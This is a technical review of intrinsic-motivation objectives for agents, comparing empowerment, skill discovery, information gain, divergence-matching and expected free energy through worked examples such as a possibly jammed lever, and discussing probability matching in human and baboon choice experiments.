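Earlier work on empowerment mostly used one action, or a fixed number of actions, and the input at the end. Hafner and colleagues use the mutual information between all future actions and all future inputs, and recover the fixed-horizon version by letting the predictor see fewer inputs. An example from Belikov shows why including the whole sequence can matter. An agent presses one of two buttons, sees nothing happen, and presses again. A light then comes on if it pressed a different button the second time. If the agent presses at random, neither press alone carries any information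 about the light, so adding up one-step rewards gives zero, even though the two presses together determine the light and carry 1 bit.

### Skills with a reverse predictor

A skill is a way of behaving that lasts for many steps. The agent draws a code z, and its policy π(a|x, z) then depends on both the code and what the agent senses. In skill discovery, the codes have no meaning at the outset. An agent with ten codes might learn to walk forward under one and hop under another, but swapping those two codes would work equally well. Karol Gregor and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 with VIC (variational intrinsic control), as an extension of empowerment. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues followed in 2018 with DIAYN ("diversity is all you need").

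The latents are the skills and the actions together:

actual: p(x, a, z) = p(z) π(a|x, z) p(x|a)

target: τ(x, a, z) = τ(x) τ(z|x) τ(a).

The reverse predictor now guesses the skill, while the actions have only a prior, as they did in maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The joint divergence is

E[log p(x|a) − log τ(x)] (control)

\+ E KL[π(a|x, z) ‖ τ(a)] (action complexity)

− E[log τ(z|x) − log p(z)] (skill discovery).

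The last line rewards skills that together produce many different inputs and overlap as little as possible, since the predictor has to tell them apart. If an agent has two skills that both choose their action at the lever by coin toss, it scores zero, because the outcome doesn't depend on the skill. If one skill always takes action 0 and the other always takes action 1, the agent scores 0.311 bits when it picks between them evenly. It would score 0.322 bits, the capacity of the lever, if it picked the second skill only 40 per cent of the time.

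VIC and its successors differ in whether they make this adjustment. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, VIC optimises the distribution from which the agent draws its skills. The VIC paper interprets the result as the empowerment of a learned channel, with skills as the messages. DIAYN keeps the distribution fixed and trains its predictor to recognise the skill from each state the agent visits. DADS, a related method from 2019, also keeps it fixed, but measures how much the skill reveals about the next state.

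The action complexity term discourages distinct skills. With a uniform prior over two actions, a skill that always takes the same action is 1 bit away from the prior, which is more than the 0.311 bits gained by keeping the two skills distinct. The agent would keep them distinct only if a designer gave the action prior less weight than it has in the divergence. So even when the divergence contains a familiar term, an agent minimising the whole sum may not behave as the familiar method does.

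In most methods, the predictor uses only the inputs the agent receives while a skill is running. Hafner and colleagues also propose including later inputs, which gives the agent a reason to finish each skill somewhere that leaves many other skills usable.

### Model parameters and hidden states

Actions and skills are variables that the agent sets. An agent can also have latents that it can only estimate, such as the parameters w of its model of the environment. The target is then an ordinary probabilistic model with a prior and a likelihood:

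actual: p(x, w) = p(w) p(x)

target: τ(x, w) = τ(w) τ(x|w).

The distribution p(w) is the agent's belief, which it forms from past inputs, and p(x) depends on its policy because the agent influences what it senses. Substituting w for z in the division into past and future gives two terms for learning the model from past inputs (complexity and accuracy), a control term and an information gain term:

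− E[log τ(w|x) − log p(w|x⁻)].

The lever that may have jammed shows how learning from past outcomes connects to choosing future actions. The agent starts with even odds that the lever works, takes action 1 and sees outcome 0. It should then lower its probability that the lever works to a third. This belief minimizes the sum of complexity and inaccuracy, which are 0.082 and 0.333 bits. The agent would learn nothing from taking action 0 next, but repeating action 1 has an expected information gain of 0.317 bits, slightly more than the first attempt had.

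Over a longer future, the agent can receive this reward one input at a time, measured as how much each new input changes its belief about w. Hafner and colleagues place VIME (2016) and Plan2Explore (2020) in this category, both of which explore to learn the parameters of a dynamics model. Hafner also co-wrote Plan2Explore.

Taken literally, the actual distribution above multiplies the agent's present belief by the probability of the inputs, which makes w independent of all future inputs. Independent variables have no mutual information, so the bound could never be positive. In the lever example, it would be minus infinity for action 1, because the average would include cases that pair a jammed lever with outcome 1, and an agent using the bound would avoid the informative action. Information gain requires a distribution in which w and future inputs depend on each other. An agent can get one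 by planning with values of w drawn from its belief and imagining the inputs that would follow, or by using the belief it will hold after the inputs arrive. The general form of the joint divergence permits both.

Different hidden variables lead to different kinds of curiosity. An agent that is uncertain about the parameters of the dynamics explores to learn how its environment works. If it is uncertain about the present state, it explores to learn what is there, for example by opening a door to see the objects behind it. If it is uncertain about the parameters of its own policy, it tries out behaviours to learn which is best. Hafner and colleagues put bootstrapped DQN, a method from 2016, in this last category. A robot that maps a building while working out its own position is resolving uncertainty about states and dynamics at once.

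The information gain term depends on the agent representing its uncertainty about its parameters. Much of machine learning keeps only a single best estimate of each parameter. Such an estimate has no entropy, so no input can carry information about it, and the information gain term is zero. Two agents with the same network and the same ignorance can therefore have different objectives if only one of them keeps a distribution over its parameters.

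### Why past actions and skills contribute nothing

The terms about the past measure how well the agent's beliefs account for inputs it has already received. The agent never observes a model parameter, so it can keep improving its belief about that parameter indefinitely. But it knows which actions it took and which skills it was running, so it has no belief about them to improve, and the information they share with past inputs is now constant. The terms for these past choices therefore drop out of the objective, and the agent treats the choices as interventions when it reasons about what to do next.

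Whether a variable has a past term depends on who set it. When someone else pulls the lever, the action is hidden from the watching agent, which must infer it from the outcome, so the same variable gains a past term. An agent that forgot its own actions would be in a similar position.

Skill discovery still uses past experience to train the reverse predictor on examples of skills and the inputs they led to. This training improves the target and tightens the information bound, but it does not revise any belief about which skill the agent used.

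| Latent variable | Target | Past term | Future term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Reward, dynamics and action prior | None | Action entropy |
| Actions | Reverse predictor for actions | None | Generalized empowerment |
| Skills | Reverse predictor for skills, with an action prior | None | Skill discovery |
| Model parameters | Prior and likelihood | Learning the model | Information gain about how the environment works |
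| Hidden states | Prior and likelihood | Learning a representation | Information gain about the present situation |
| Policy parameters | Prior and likelihood | Belief about which policy is best | Information gain about the best policy |

Each row can also include a task reward, and an agent with several kinds of latent variable combines their terms. For example, an agent that learned a world model and a set of skills would have reasons to investigate its surroundings and to make its skills easy to tell apart.

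### Whether generalized empowerment is empowerment

Generalized empowerment is an average under the policy the agent follows, whereas Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment as a maximum over action distributions. *Keep Your Options Open* describes empowerment as quantifying the options "available and visible to the organism", which can include options the organism doesn't take.

In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. They expect most people to say yes, even those with no bottle to open. The corkscrew raises empowerment as a capacity because of what its owner could do with it. It raises realised empowerment only if the owner sometimes uses it and sometimes doesn't, since an action that never varies carries no information.

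At the lever, the capacity is 0.322 bits and the fair-coin agent realises 0.311. The gap is small only because that agent's mix of actions happens to be close to the maximising one. An agent that always takes action 0 realises nothing. If its lever jammed, generalized empowerment would give the agent no reason to repair the lever, because generalized empowerment would be zero before and after the repair, whereas empowerment would rise from zero to 0.322 bits.

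Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this gap the capacity margin and argue that it should be common, because someone who knows what they want and how to get it has little reason to randomise. Once their goal is known, their actions give no further information about the outcome. An observer who does not know the goal can still learn from the actions, but only up to the number of bits needed to identify it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that pursuing a goal and maximising realised information are opposite activities.

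The two measures can also rank situations in opposite orders. In one of their examples, a robot chooses which of two interfaces to give a person who has one of four equally likely goals and three steps to act. The first interface has seven switches that the person can flip freely, but it blocks every goal. The second lets the person reach any of the goals. A robot that maximised capacity would choose the first interface, which has a capacity of 9 bits, compared with 3.70 bits for the second. But a person pursuing a goal realises 0 bits with the first interface and 2 bits with the second, which is all the information there is about which goal they have.

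This example is deliberately extreme. For a more typical comparison, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, any of which might be the person's goal. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits and realised information averaged 0.497. When the situations were compared in groups of 50, the same one scored highest on both measures in 57.8 per cent of groups. So realised information tracks capacity fairly well in ordinary cases, but it is an unreliable substitute when an agent has to choose the best situation to be in.

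This does not make capacity the better objective, because capacity can reward influence that serves no purpose, as it does with the switches. An agent that sought realised information would avoid that mistake in that example. But realised information has a different failing, which Belikov illustrates with a robot that holds a notebook. To maximise the information between what it writes and what it later reads, the robot should fill the notebook with random symbols. An agent that sought capacity would want the notebook within reach but would have no reason to write in it.

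### Influence or imitation

The measure also differs from capacity when it is extended to whole sequences. Klyubin and colleagues calculate capacity with the sequence of actions fixed in advance, so any relation between actions and inputs must come from the actions' effects. Under the agent's own policy, actions also respond to inputs, and mutual information does not distinguish this response from the actions' effects.

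Belikov describes a dealer who draws cards at random and stacks them on a table, while a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. After ten cards, anyone who looks at the stack can work out all ten gestures. The mutual information between the gestures and the inputs is 10 bits, and all 10 count toward the robot's empowerment under the generalized formula, even though the robot had no effect on the cards.

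One possible repair would replace p(a), the overall probability of the actions, with the probability the policy gave each action when it was taken. Each gesture is certain once the robot has seen the card, so copying earns nothing. But Belikov warns that the result is no longer a mutual information and can be negative. If the dealer removes each card after showing it, the predictor has to guess, and the robot loses 1 bit per card.

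Directed information, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take from James Massey's work on channels with feedback, avoids both problems. It sums the information that the actions so far give about each new input, beyond what earlier inputs gave. The robot's gestures give no information about the next card, so the robot scores zero. Directed information is also never negative, and its maximum over policies is the closed-loop form of empowerment. Generalized empowerment built on directed information would measure influence, but it would not be the term derived from the joint divergence.

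### Potential and realised empowerment

Hafner and colleagues anticipate the objection about capacity. They distinguish "potential" empowerment, which they recognise as the original idea, from "realized" empowerment, and they present their term as a generalisation of realized empowerment. They therefore do not confuse the two, but the distinction supports a narrower claim than the one in the abstract of *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, which lists empowerment, without qualification, among the objectives that a single principle explains.

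The reply has more support when empowerment is computed in large environments. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, a review of intrinsic motivations, describes a 2015 method by Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende as an approximation of open-loop empowerment, and VIC as an approximation of closed-loop empowerment. Both methods rely on the same information bound as the joint divergence. Belikov notes that a designer can train a policy both to approach the capacity of each state and to visit states where the capacity is high. If the objective included nothing else, an agent at the lever would settle on θ = 0.4, and the two figures would be equal.

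In the joint divergence, however, something else does enter. With uniform preferences over outcomes and a perfect reverse predictor, the fair-coin agent has a divergence of 0.189 bits, while an agent at θ = 0.4 has one of 0.278. The control term outweighs the small gain in information, so minimising the divergence moves the agent away from the distribution that achieves capacity. (How much of the reward for information survives in the total is a larger question, and it applies to information gain as well.)

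A designer can still get potential empowerment by calculating the capacity of each state and using it as the reward r(x) in the target. The agent would then move toward states with many options. But the designer could use any other calculated quantity as the reward in the same way, so this method does not derive empowerment from the divergence.

More recently, in *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to assess agency in AI systems that keeps empowerment separate from expected free energy, the score that active inference gives to plans. Their co-authors include Friston and Polani, one of the originators of empowerment. The agents choose actions in a small maze by minimising expected free energy. Wilson and colleagues define empowerment as the channel capacity between actions and anticipated observations, and use it to distinguish agents with no, intermediate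 and high agency. They argue that exploration increases empowerment and that empowerment makes exploration possible, but they do not derive one from the other.

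## The case that exploration comes from matching a distribution

Designers usually make an agent curious by adding an information bonus to its reward. In *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, Beren Millidge, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley asked which objectives already contain such a bonus. They concluded that it appears when an agent tries to match a whole distribution of outcomes, but not when it only tries to get the outcomes it prefers. Unlike Hafner and colleagues, they start from inputs alone and bring in latents to interpret the result.

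### Two ways to pursue a preference

Suppose an agent carries out a plan a, after which future inputs arrive with distribution p(x|a). Its preferences are a target τ(x) over those inputs. It could then have either of two objectives:

maximise E[log τ(x)] (evidence objective)

minimise KL[p(x|a) ‖ τ(x)] = −E[log τ(x)] − H(x|a) (divergence objective).

The evidence and divergence objectives differ by one term, H(x|a), the entropy of the future inputs under the plan. An evidence agent acts to get the most preferred input as often as it can, while a divergence agent also acts to get the less preferred ones, each in proportion to its probability under the target. If the target puts nearly all its weight on one outcome, the two agents behave alike.

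Millidge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a target made of two bell curves, with means of 1 and 4 and variances of 1 and 0.4, respectively. A program adjusted the means and variances of two more bell curves, which represented the inputs the agent expected. Under the evidence objective, the expected inputs shrank to a sharp spike at the target's highest point. Under the divergence objective, they almost exactly matched the target. Both results follow from the definitions, since a spike at the highest point maximises the average of log τ(x), and the program was free to copy the target. The simulation illustrates matching, but it has no environment, actions or hidden state, so it does not test whether matching leads to exploration.

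### Splitting the entropy

The link to exploration comes from a hidden state z, such as whether a lever works. Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives

H(x|a) = H(x|z, a) + I(x; z|a).

The uncertainty about future inputs is the noise that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state, plus the information that the inputs carry about that state. Substituting this into the divergence objective gives

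KL[p(x|a) ‖ τ(x)] = E KL[p(x|z, a) ‖ τ(x)] − I(x; z|a).

The subtracted term is the expected information gain. (The published version of the entropy equation has minus signs in front of both terms on the right, which would make the entropy negative.)

Take the lever that may have jammed, with even odds, and a target that makes outcome 0 three times as likely as outcome 1. In bits:

| Action | Entropy of the outcome | Information gain | Noise | Evidence objective (higher is better) | Divergence objective (lower is better) |
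|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.415 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 | −0.811 | 0 |

The evidence agent takes action 0 and never finds out whether the lever works. The divergence agent takes action 1 and can expect to learn something. But its objective rewards all 0.811 bits of variety, counting noise as much as information, which is a problem for the objective as a whole. The target must also be varied enough, because the divergence agent takes action 0 too once the target gives outcome 0 a probability above about 0.905.

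Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, goes too far when it describes evidence agents as pursuing their goals while learning as little as possible. If the target makes both outcomes equally likely, the evidence objective is −1 bit for either action, and the agent is indifferent to information. The apparent aversion to information comes from rewriting the evidence objective as minus the divergence, minus the entropy, but the divergence contains its own entropy term, which cancels the other.

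### The term missing from control as inference

Control as inference is a family of methods that includes the soft actor-critic. It treats planning as a question about the past of an imagined success: given that things went well, what did the agent probably do? Let s stand for success, with a probability τ(s|a) that grows exponentially with the reward for action a, and let τ(a) be the action prior. For any policy π(a),

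log τ(s) = log Σ π(a) τ(a) τ(s|a)/π(a) ≥ E[log τ(s|a)] − KL[π(a) ‖ τ(a)].

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. If the reward for each action is its evidence objective, the right-hand side is the expected evidence objective minus the action complexity, which is the maximum entropy objective again. Its only entropy term is for the agent's actions, so it has no entropy of future inputs to split into information gain and noise. An agent with this objective explores by acting at random, which Millidge and colleagues consider too slow when there are many possible actions and rewards are rare.

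Hidden states add two more penalties, which Millidge derives in his thesis. One is for inputs that the hidden state predicts imprecisely, and the other is for beliefs that move away from their prior. Averaged over future inputs, the second penalty equals the expected information gain, so the agent is penalized for what it expects to learn. At the lever that may have jammed, action 1 is penalized 0.5 bits for noise and 0.311 bits for the change in belief, while action 0 has no penalty. With equal rewards for the two outcomes, the agent would choose action 1 only 36 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if it ignored the hidden state.

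Millidge and colleagues call KL control the only widely used method with a divergence objective. But researchers have applied it to systems whose state the agent can see completely, which leaves no hidden state to learn about. (Expected free energy contains an information gain term, but they find that it is not a consistent bound on either objective.)

### The joint divergence as an upper bound

The joint divergence of Hafner and colleagues is an upper bound on the divergence objective, but whether an agent that minimises it also explores depends on the target.

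In the main example that Millidge and colleagues work through, the target is an accurate model of the world, m(x, z), multiplied by the preferences, d(x). The product need not sum to one. With F for the variational free energy of an input under the model,

KL[p(x, z) ‖ m(x, z) d(x)] = E[F] + KL[p(x) ‖ d(x)].

They read this as a perceptual objective plus a divergence objective for control. This reading causes no problem for past inputs, because the agent can only adjust its beliefs. But for future inputs, its actions affect both parts. If its beliefs are exact, F is the surprise of each input, which averages to the entropy H(x). The divergence on the right contains −H(x), so the entropies cancel and leave −E[log d(x)]. Minimising this is the evidence objective again.

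With the three-to-one preferences from before, action 1 now scores 0.811 + 0 and action 0 scores 0 + 0.415, so the agent takes action 0, which has the lower score, and learns nothing. The joint divergence is still an upper bound, but the gap is widest for the varied inputs that a divergence agent would seek. The target m(z|x) d(x), which takes only the beliefs about latents from the model, avoids this problem. If those beliefs are exact, it gives the divergence objective itself.

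### Empowerment and learning about the past

So far the plan has been fixed. To get a term resembling empowerment, Millidge and colleagues let the agent draw its actions from a distribution and treat those actions as latent variables. They also separate the past from the future.

Let u⁻ stand for past states and actions and u⁺ for those to come, and suppose that future inputs depend on the past only through u⁺. Given the past inputs x⁻, the same split of the entropy now gives

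KL[p(x⁺|x⁻) ‖ τ(x⁺)] = E KL[p(x⁺|u⁺) ‖ τ(x⁺)] − I(u⁻, u⁺; x⁺|x⁻).

The chain rule for mutual information then divides the subtracted term:

I(u⁻, u⁺; x⁺|x⁻)

= I(u⁺; x⁺|u⁻, x⁻) (generalized empowerment)

\+ I(u⁻; x⁺|x⁻) (filtering).

Generalized empowerment is the information that future inputs will provide about future states and actions, beyond what the past already provides. Like Hafner and colleagues' term of the same name, it measures realised influence. It also mixes influence with curiosity, because u⁺ includes states the agent may only be observing.

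The filtering term has no counterpart among the familiar intrinsic motivations. It rewards an agent for learning later what was happening earlier, including the effects of its own actions. Millidge and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze that pulls a lever, which unlocks either door A or door B. If the two are equally likely, the rat learns which one it unlocked by trying a door, and the term equals 1 bit. They suggest that this reward might push agents to build causal models of their actions, but they have not tested this.

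Their version of the term measures what future states, as well as future inputs, would reveal about the past. An unlocked door stays unlocked, so the future state of the doors reveals what the lever did even if the rat never goes near them. The rat would get the full bit for sitting still, and generalized empowerment would have to drop to −1 bit to keep the total correct. The equation above measures only what future inputs would reveal, which gives the rat a reason to go and check the doors.

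### Does matching a distribution produce probability matching?

Millidge and colleagues also claim to explain probability matching, a puzzle from psychology. Suppose one option pays nine times in ten and the other pays one time in ten. Always choosing the better option would pay 90 per cent of the time. Many people instead choose it only about 90 per cent of the time, which pays 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. According to Millidge and colleagues, minimising a divergence objective produces exactly this behaviour, so it need not be simply irrational.

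The arithmetic does not support their claim if the target is a distribution over outcomes, as it is in their definition. An agent that chooses the better option with probability θ is rewarded with probability 0.1 + 0.8θ. If its target is to be rewarded 90 per cent of the time, it must set θ to 1. It would match, choosing the better option 90 per cent of the time, only if its target were 82 per cent, and that figure changes with the odds. The table shows how often matching would be rewarded at various odds, and what an agent would do if it always aimed to be rewarded 58 per cent of the time.

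| Chances of payment | Payment rate under matching | Choices of the better option with a 58% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 82% | 60% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 68% | 63% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 52% | 90% |

The agent matches only at 70–30. It chooses the better option less often as that option improves, because a good option overshoots the target. These figures also assume that the agent can choose at random, but the definition has it pick a fixed sequence of actions. If the target is independent and identical across trials, the best fixed sequence uses only one option.

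Matching does follow if the target is over choices. A target that gives the better option a probability of 0.9 makes the agent choose it 90 per cent of the time, whatever that pays. The question is then where such a target comes from, and control as inference offers one answer. Let success simply mean being paid, so that τ(s|a) is 0.9 for one option and 0.1 for the other, and let the action prior be even. The belief about which action led to success is

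τ(a|s) = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

for the better option. An agent that draws its choices from this belief matches at any odds in the table. Awkwardly for the proposal, this explanation of matching comes from the side of the divide that is supposed to lack exploration.

Something similar may happen in models of human choice. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021) notes that researchers modelling people usually sample actions from the probabilities that active inference assigns to those actions, instead of always taking the action with the best score. The randomness in the choices then comes from the sampling, which can be used with scores from any objective.

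Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, derive a matching rule differently. They describe a goal as a preference over distributions of whole histories, meaning sequences of actions and outcomes. For a choice between two options, they consider all distributions with a given expected number of wins and minimise the KL divergence from the nearest of these to the distribution the policy produces. The best policy chooses each option as often as it is chosen under that nearest distribution, which Amir and colleagues compare to human probability matching. But the policy matches how often each option is chosen in successful histories, which need not equal the option's probability of winning. If the options win with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the goal is to win nine trials in ten, only a policy that always chooses the better option meets the goal exactly.

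### What people and baboons do

If matching were a form of exploration, people should match less when their choices cannot teach them anything. DiBerardino and Anderson (2025), in *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations*, describe a 2009 experiment in which Derek Koehler and Greta James told people that an urn held 30 green marbles and 10 red ones, and paid them 50 cents for each correct guess. Most people matched, which gives an expected success rate of 62.5 per cent, whereas always guessing green gives 75 per cent.

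In their own experiments, DiBerardino and Anderson had 281 students play hide-and-seek on a computer against simulated children. The screen showed the probability of each room, and after every attempt the game revealed where the child was, so a player learned the same amount whichever room they chose. In the laboratory, most students seeking a child in two rooms still matched, though a few always chose the likelier room. Students who played online maximised more. Neither experiment offered information gain about the odds, so curiosity about them cannot explain the matching.

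When students had to hide from the children instead, they reversed their choices. DiBerardino and Anderson call the hiding counterpart of matching "antimatching". If a child searched one of two rooms three quarters of the time, an antimatching student would hide there a quarter of the time. They extend this to n rooms by choosing each room with probability 2/n minus the child's probability, with a correction where the result is negative. The students' hiding choices fitted a mixture of antimatching and always picking the room the child searched least. The students were therefore not just copying the frequencies they saw, and any target distribution over choices would have to change with the task.

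A rule in which people draw their choices from beliefs about which actions succeed predicts the same reversal with two rooms. With five rooms, however, most are fairly safe, so the rule would move people only a quarter as far from an even spread as antimatching does. The rule seems to understate how strongly people avoid the likelier rooms.

Matching is also less common than people tend to think. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, paid adults to predict which shape would bring a reward, over 480 trials. With two shapes at odds of 70–30, 13 of the 39 participants were maximising in the last 60 trials, 11 were matching and 8 were in between, while most of the others seemed to choose at random. With three shapes at 70–15–15, 26 of 39 maximised and only 2 matched. Guinea baboons, working for food, all ended up maximising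 in both versions.

No fixed target accounts for this shift. With a target over choices that copied the odds, the best shape would be chosen 70 per cent of the time in both tasks. A target over outcomes that produced 70 per cent with two shapes would produce 78 per cent with three. One could reply that people switch to the evidence objective when a task gets harder, and that baboons use it from the start, but then whatever makes people switch explains the shift.

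Saldana and colleagues instead favour the explanation that people match because they are looking for patterns in a random sequence. They think a third shape makes the search harder, so people give up and settle for the best option. They cite supporting findings that people who match do better when a pattern really exists, and that people maximise more when told that the sequence is random. They also cite an experiment that counts against this explanation, because people matched even though they saw only summary figures and made all their predictions at once, which left little opportunity to look for patterns.

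Several other explanations remain in play:

- Matching may be a quick intuitive response that people abandon only after some thought. Koehler and James found that people maximised more once someone had mentioned the strategy, and that many who had matched later recognised maximising as better. It is then odd that young children and monkeys, who presumably deliberate less, often maximise.
- People may expect the odds to change, in which case sampling the worse option now and then would be sensible.
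- A population in which everyone makes the same choice can die out when that choice fails, so evolution might favour variety. Saldana and colleagues doubt that this applies to laboratory tasks, where the less likely option never brings an exceptional gain.
- *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes the behaviour to exploration together with the extra weight that people give to recent outcomes.

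The expectation of change is closest to Millidge and colleagues' view. They acknowledge that a divergence agent earns less when the odds are fixed, but predict that its exploration will more than make up for this when the odds change or the task has a hidden structure. They offer no simulation to support this prediction, and they leave the question of whether people minimise a divergence at all to future experiments.

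Matching may not require any objective over distributions. *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding* (2021) models matching with a simple linear learning rule that converges on it. One such rule, for tasks that reveal the right answer after every choice, moves the choice probabilities a small step toward the option that was correct. If one option is correct 90 per cent of the time, the learner ends up choosing it about 90 per cent of the time, even though the rule has no target distribution and assigns no value to information.

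## The case for expected free energy

Active inference scores plans with a quantity that is neither the evidence objective nor the divergence objective. This is the expected free energy, and a lower value means a better plan. For a plan a, hidden states z and future inputs x, it is

G(a) = E[log p(z|a) − log τ(x, z)].

The average is over the inputs and hidden states that the agent predicts under the plan, so p is now the agent's forecast, which may be wrong. The usual target is τ(x) p(z|x, a), which combines preferences about inputs with the conclusions the agent would draw from them. With that target,

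G(a) = −E[log τ(x)] − I(x; z|a) (preferred outcomes and information gain)

= KL[p(x|a) ‖ τ(x)] + H(x|z, a) (risk and ambiguity).

Risk is the mismatch between predicted and preferred inputs. Ambiguity is the noise that would remain in the inputs if the agent knew the hidden state. The second line follows from the first because the entropy of the inputs is the sum of information and noise. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the two forms are equal but does not cover where G comes from.

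At the lever that may have jammed, with preferences of three to one for outcome 0, the terms in bits are:

| Action | Cost of outcomes, −E[log τ(x)] | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Action 1 scores 0.396 bits worse on outcomes and gains only 0.311 bits of information, so the agent prefers action 0. It would switch to action 1 if the target gave outcome 0 a probability below about 0.70. The divergence agent switches at 0.905, because its objective has no penalty for noise.

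In practice, active inference agents usually choose among several plans probabilistically. Each plan's weight is the product of exp(−G) (with G in nats), a prior that can represent habit, and a measure of how well the plan fits the inputs so far. If exp(−G) were the only factor, the agent at the lever would take action 1 about 49 per cent of the time.

*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a review of versions of G that use neural networks, includes a second information gain, about the parameters of the agent's model. It also allows preferences about hidden states, as when an animal wants to be warm, not just to feel warm. Risk then becomes KL[p(z|a) ‖ τ(z)]. This version of G is larger than the one with preferences about inputs by E KL[p(z|x, a) ‖ τ(z|x)], the gap between the beliefs the agent would form and those its target implies. The review treats the two versions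 as equivalent by assuming the gap is negligible.

### Why plan by expected free energy?

The oldest argument is a reductio. According to the free energy principle, an agent changes all its internal states to lower free energy, including those that determine its actions. An agent that expected to follow plans with high free energy would contradict the principle, so it must expect to choose plans with low free energy. Since it has not yet seen the future inputs, it has to average over them. Friston, Parr and their colleagues identify this average with the expected free energy, G. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) dispute that the two are the same in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*

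*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) argues from the physics of systems that persist by returning to a characteristic range of states, their steady state. The paper derives, as a corollary, that G is an upper bound on the surprise of such a system's future internal and active states. Paths with low G would then lead back to states typical of the system. Millidge and colleagues reply that this argument derives G from a more general free energy, which then needs its own justification.

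Another argument for G is that it includes several other objectives as special cases. Friston, Da Costa, Parr and others make this argument in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), which calls G "a fairly universal objective function". If the agent has no preferences between inputs, G leaves only information gain, which is Lindley's measure of the value of an experiment. If there is nothing to learn, it leaves expected log preference, which is ordinary expected reward when τ comes from exponentiating a reward. If there is no ambiguity, it leaves KL control. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) similarly describes G as a union of Bayesian decision theory and the optimal design of experiments.

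However, any weighted sum of reward and information gain would reduce to one or the other in the same circumstances. G sets the weight to one, so one bit of information compensates for inputs half as probable under the preferences. The designer still controls this trade-off by choosing how sharp the preferences are. Softening the odds at the lever from 3:1 to 1.73:1 leaves the same outcome preferred but halves the extra penalty for action 1, to 0.198 bits, and the agent then explores.

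### The free energy of the future

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* asks what one would get by extending variational free energy into the future as directly as possible. The result should still be a divergence between a belief formed after seeing the input and a model, and it should still be an upper bound on surprise. Millidge and colleagues average the ordinary formula over predicted inputs and call the result the free energy of the future:

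FEF(a) = E[log p(z|x, a) − log τ(x, z)]

= −E[log τ(x|z)] + I(x; z|a).

The only difference from G is that the belief in the first term is the one the agent will hold after the input, instead of the one it holds before. Subtracting the two formulas gives

G(a) = FEF(a) − I(x; z|a).

Information gain therefore has a plus sign in the natural extension of free energy and a minus sign in G. Millidge and colleagues conclude that G rewards exploration because its definition subtracts information gain from a quantity that does not reward exploration. They also point out that G is a lower bound on the expected surprise under the preferences, unless the agent's approximate beliefs contain large errors. Because it is a lower bound, minimising G does not guarantee that the expected surprise will fall. For action 1 at the lever, G is 0.5 bits and the expected surprise is 0.811 bits.

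Their stronger claim, that an agent minimising the free energy of the future explores as little as possible, is true only for some targets. With the usual target, τ(x) p(z|x, a), the later belief appears in both terms and cancels. This leaves the evidence objective, −E[log τ(x)], which neither rewards nor penalises information gain. The agent does avoid information when a designer specifies the preferred inputs separately for each hidden state, because the accuracy term then contains no information gain to offset the penalty.

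### The free energy of the expected future

To keep the exploration but derive it from a principle, Millidge and colleagues propose that an agent should minimise the difference between what it predicts and what it wants:

FEEF(a) = KL[p(x, z|a) ‖ τ(x, z)]

= E KL[p(x|z, a) ‖ τ(x)] − I(x; z|a)

= G(a) − H(x|z, a).

This objective, called the free energy of the expected future, is the joint divergence of Hafner and colleagues applied to one plan. With the usual target, it equals the divergence objective. Once an input has arrived, the distribution over it collapses to a single value and the formula, unlike G, becomes ordinary variational free energy, so the agent can use one objective for both perception and planning.

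| Score at the lever, in bits | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.415 | 0.811 |
| Expected free energy | 0.415 | 0.5 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.415 | 0 |

Millidge and colleagues describe their objective, the free energy of the expected future, as a nearly direct replacement for G that produces identical exploration. The two objectives have the same information gain term, but their agents can still behave differently, as in the lever example. The new objective also favors noise. Suppose an agent has equal preferences for 16 pictures and can watch either a screen that shows them at random or one that always shows the same picture. Neither screen reveals anything about a hidden state. G is 4 bits for both screens, but the free energy of the expected future is 0 bits for the random screen and 4 bits for the still one, so an agent minimizing it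 would watch the random screen. The usual definition seems better in this respect, even if its derivation is worse.

The proposal also requires the agent to keep an accurate model for making predictions and a biased copy that describes what it wants. Millidge and colleagues see this as an advantage, since an agent with only the biased model would make biased predictions. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) extends the objective to the parameters of the model, so the agent also seeks inputs from which it can learn how its environment works.

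*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* does not recommend abandoning G. It leaves open which of these quantities, if any, the free energy principle requires, and whether the original continuous-time theory could supply the missing derivation.

### Expected free energy as ordinary inference

Recent work tries to close the gap by changing the agent's model instead of the objective. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves that minimising ordinary variational free energy leads to planning with G if the model includes extra factors called epistemic priors. The 2026 paper of the same title restates the result and matches the priors to risk, ambiguity and novelty (information gain about parameters).

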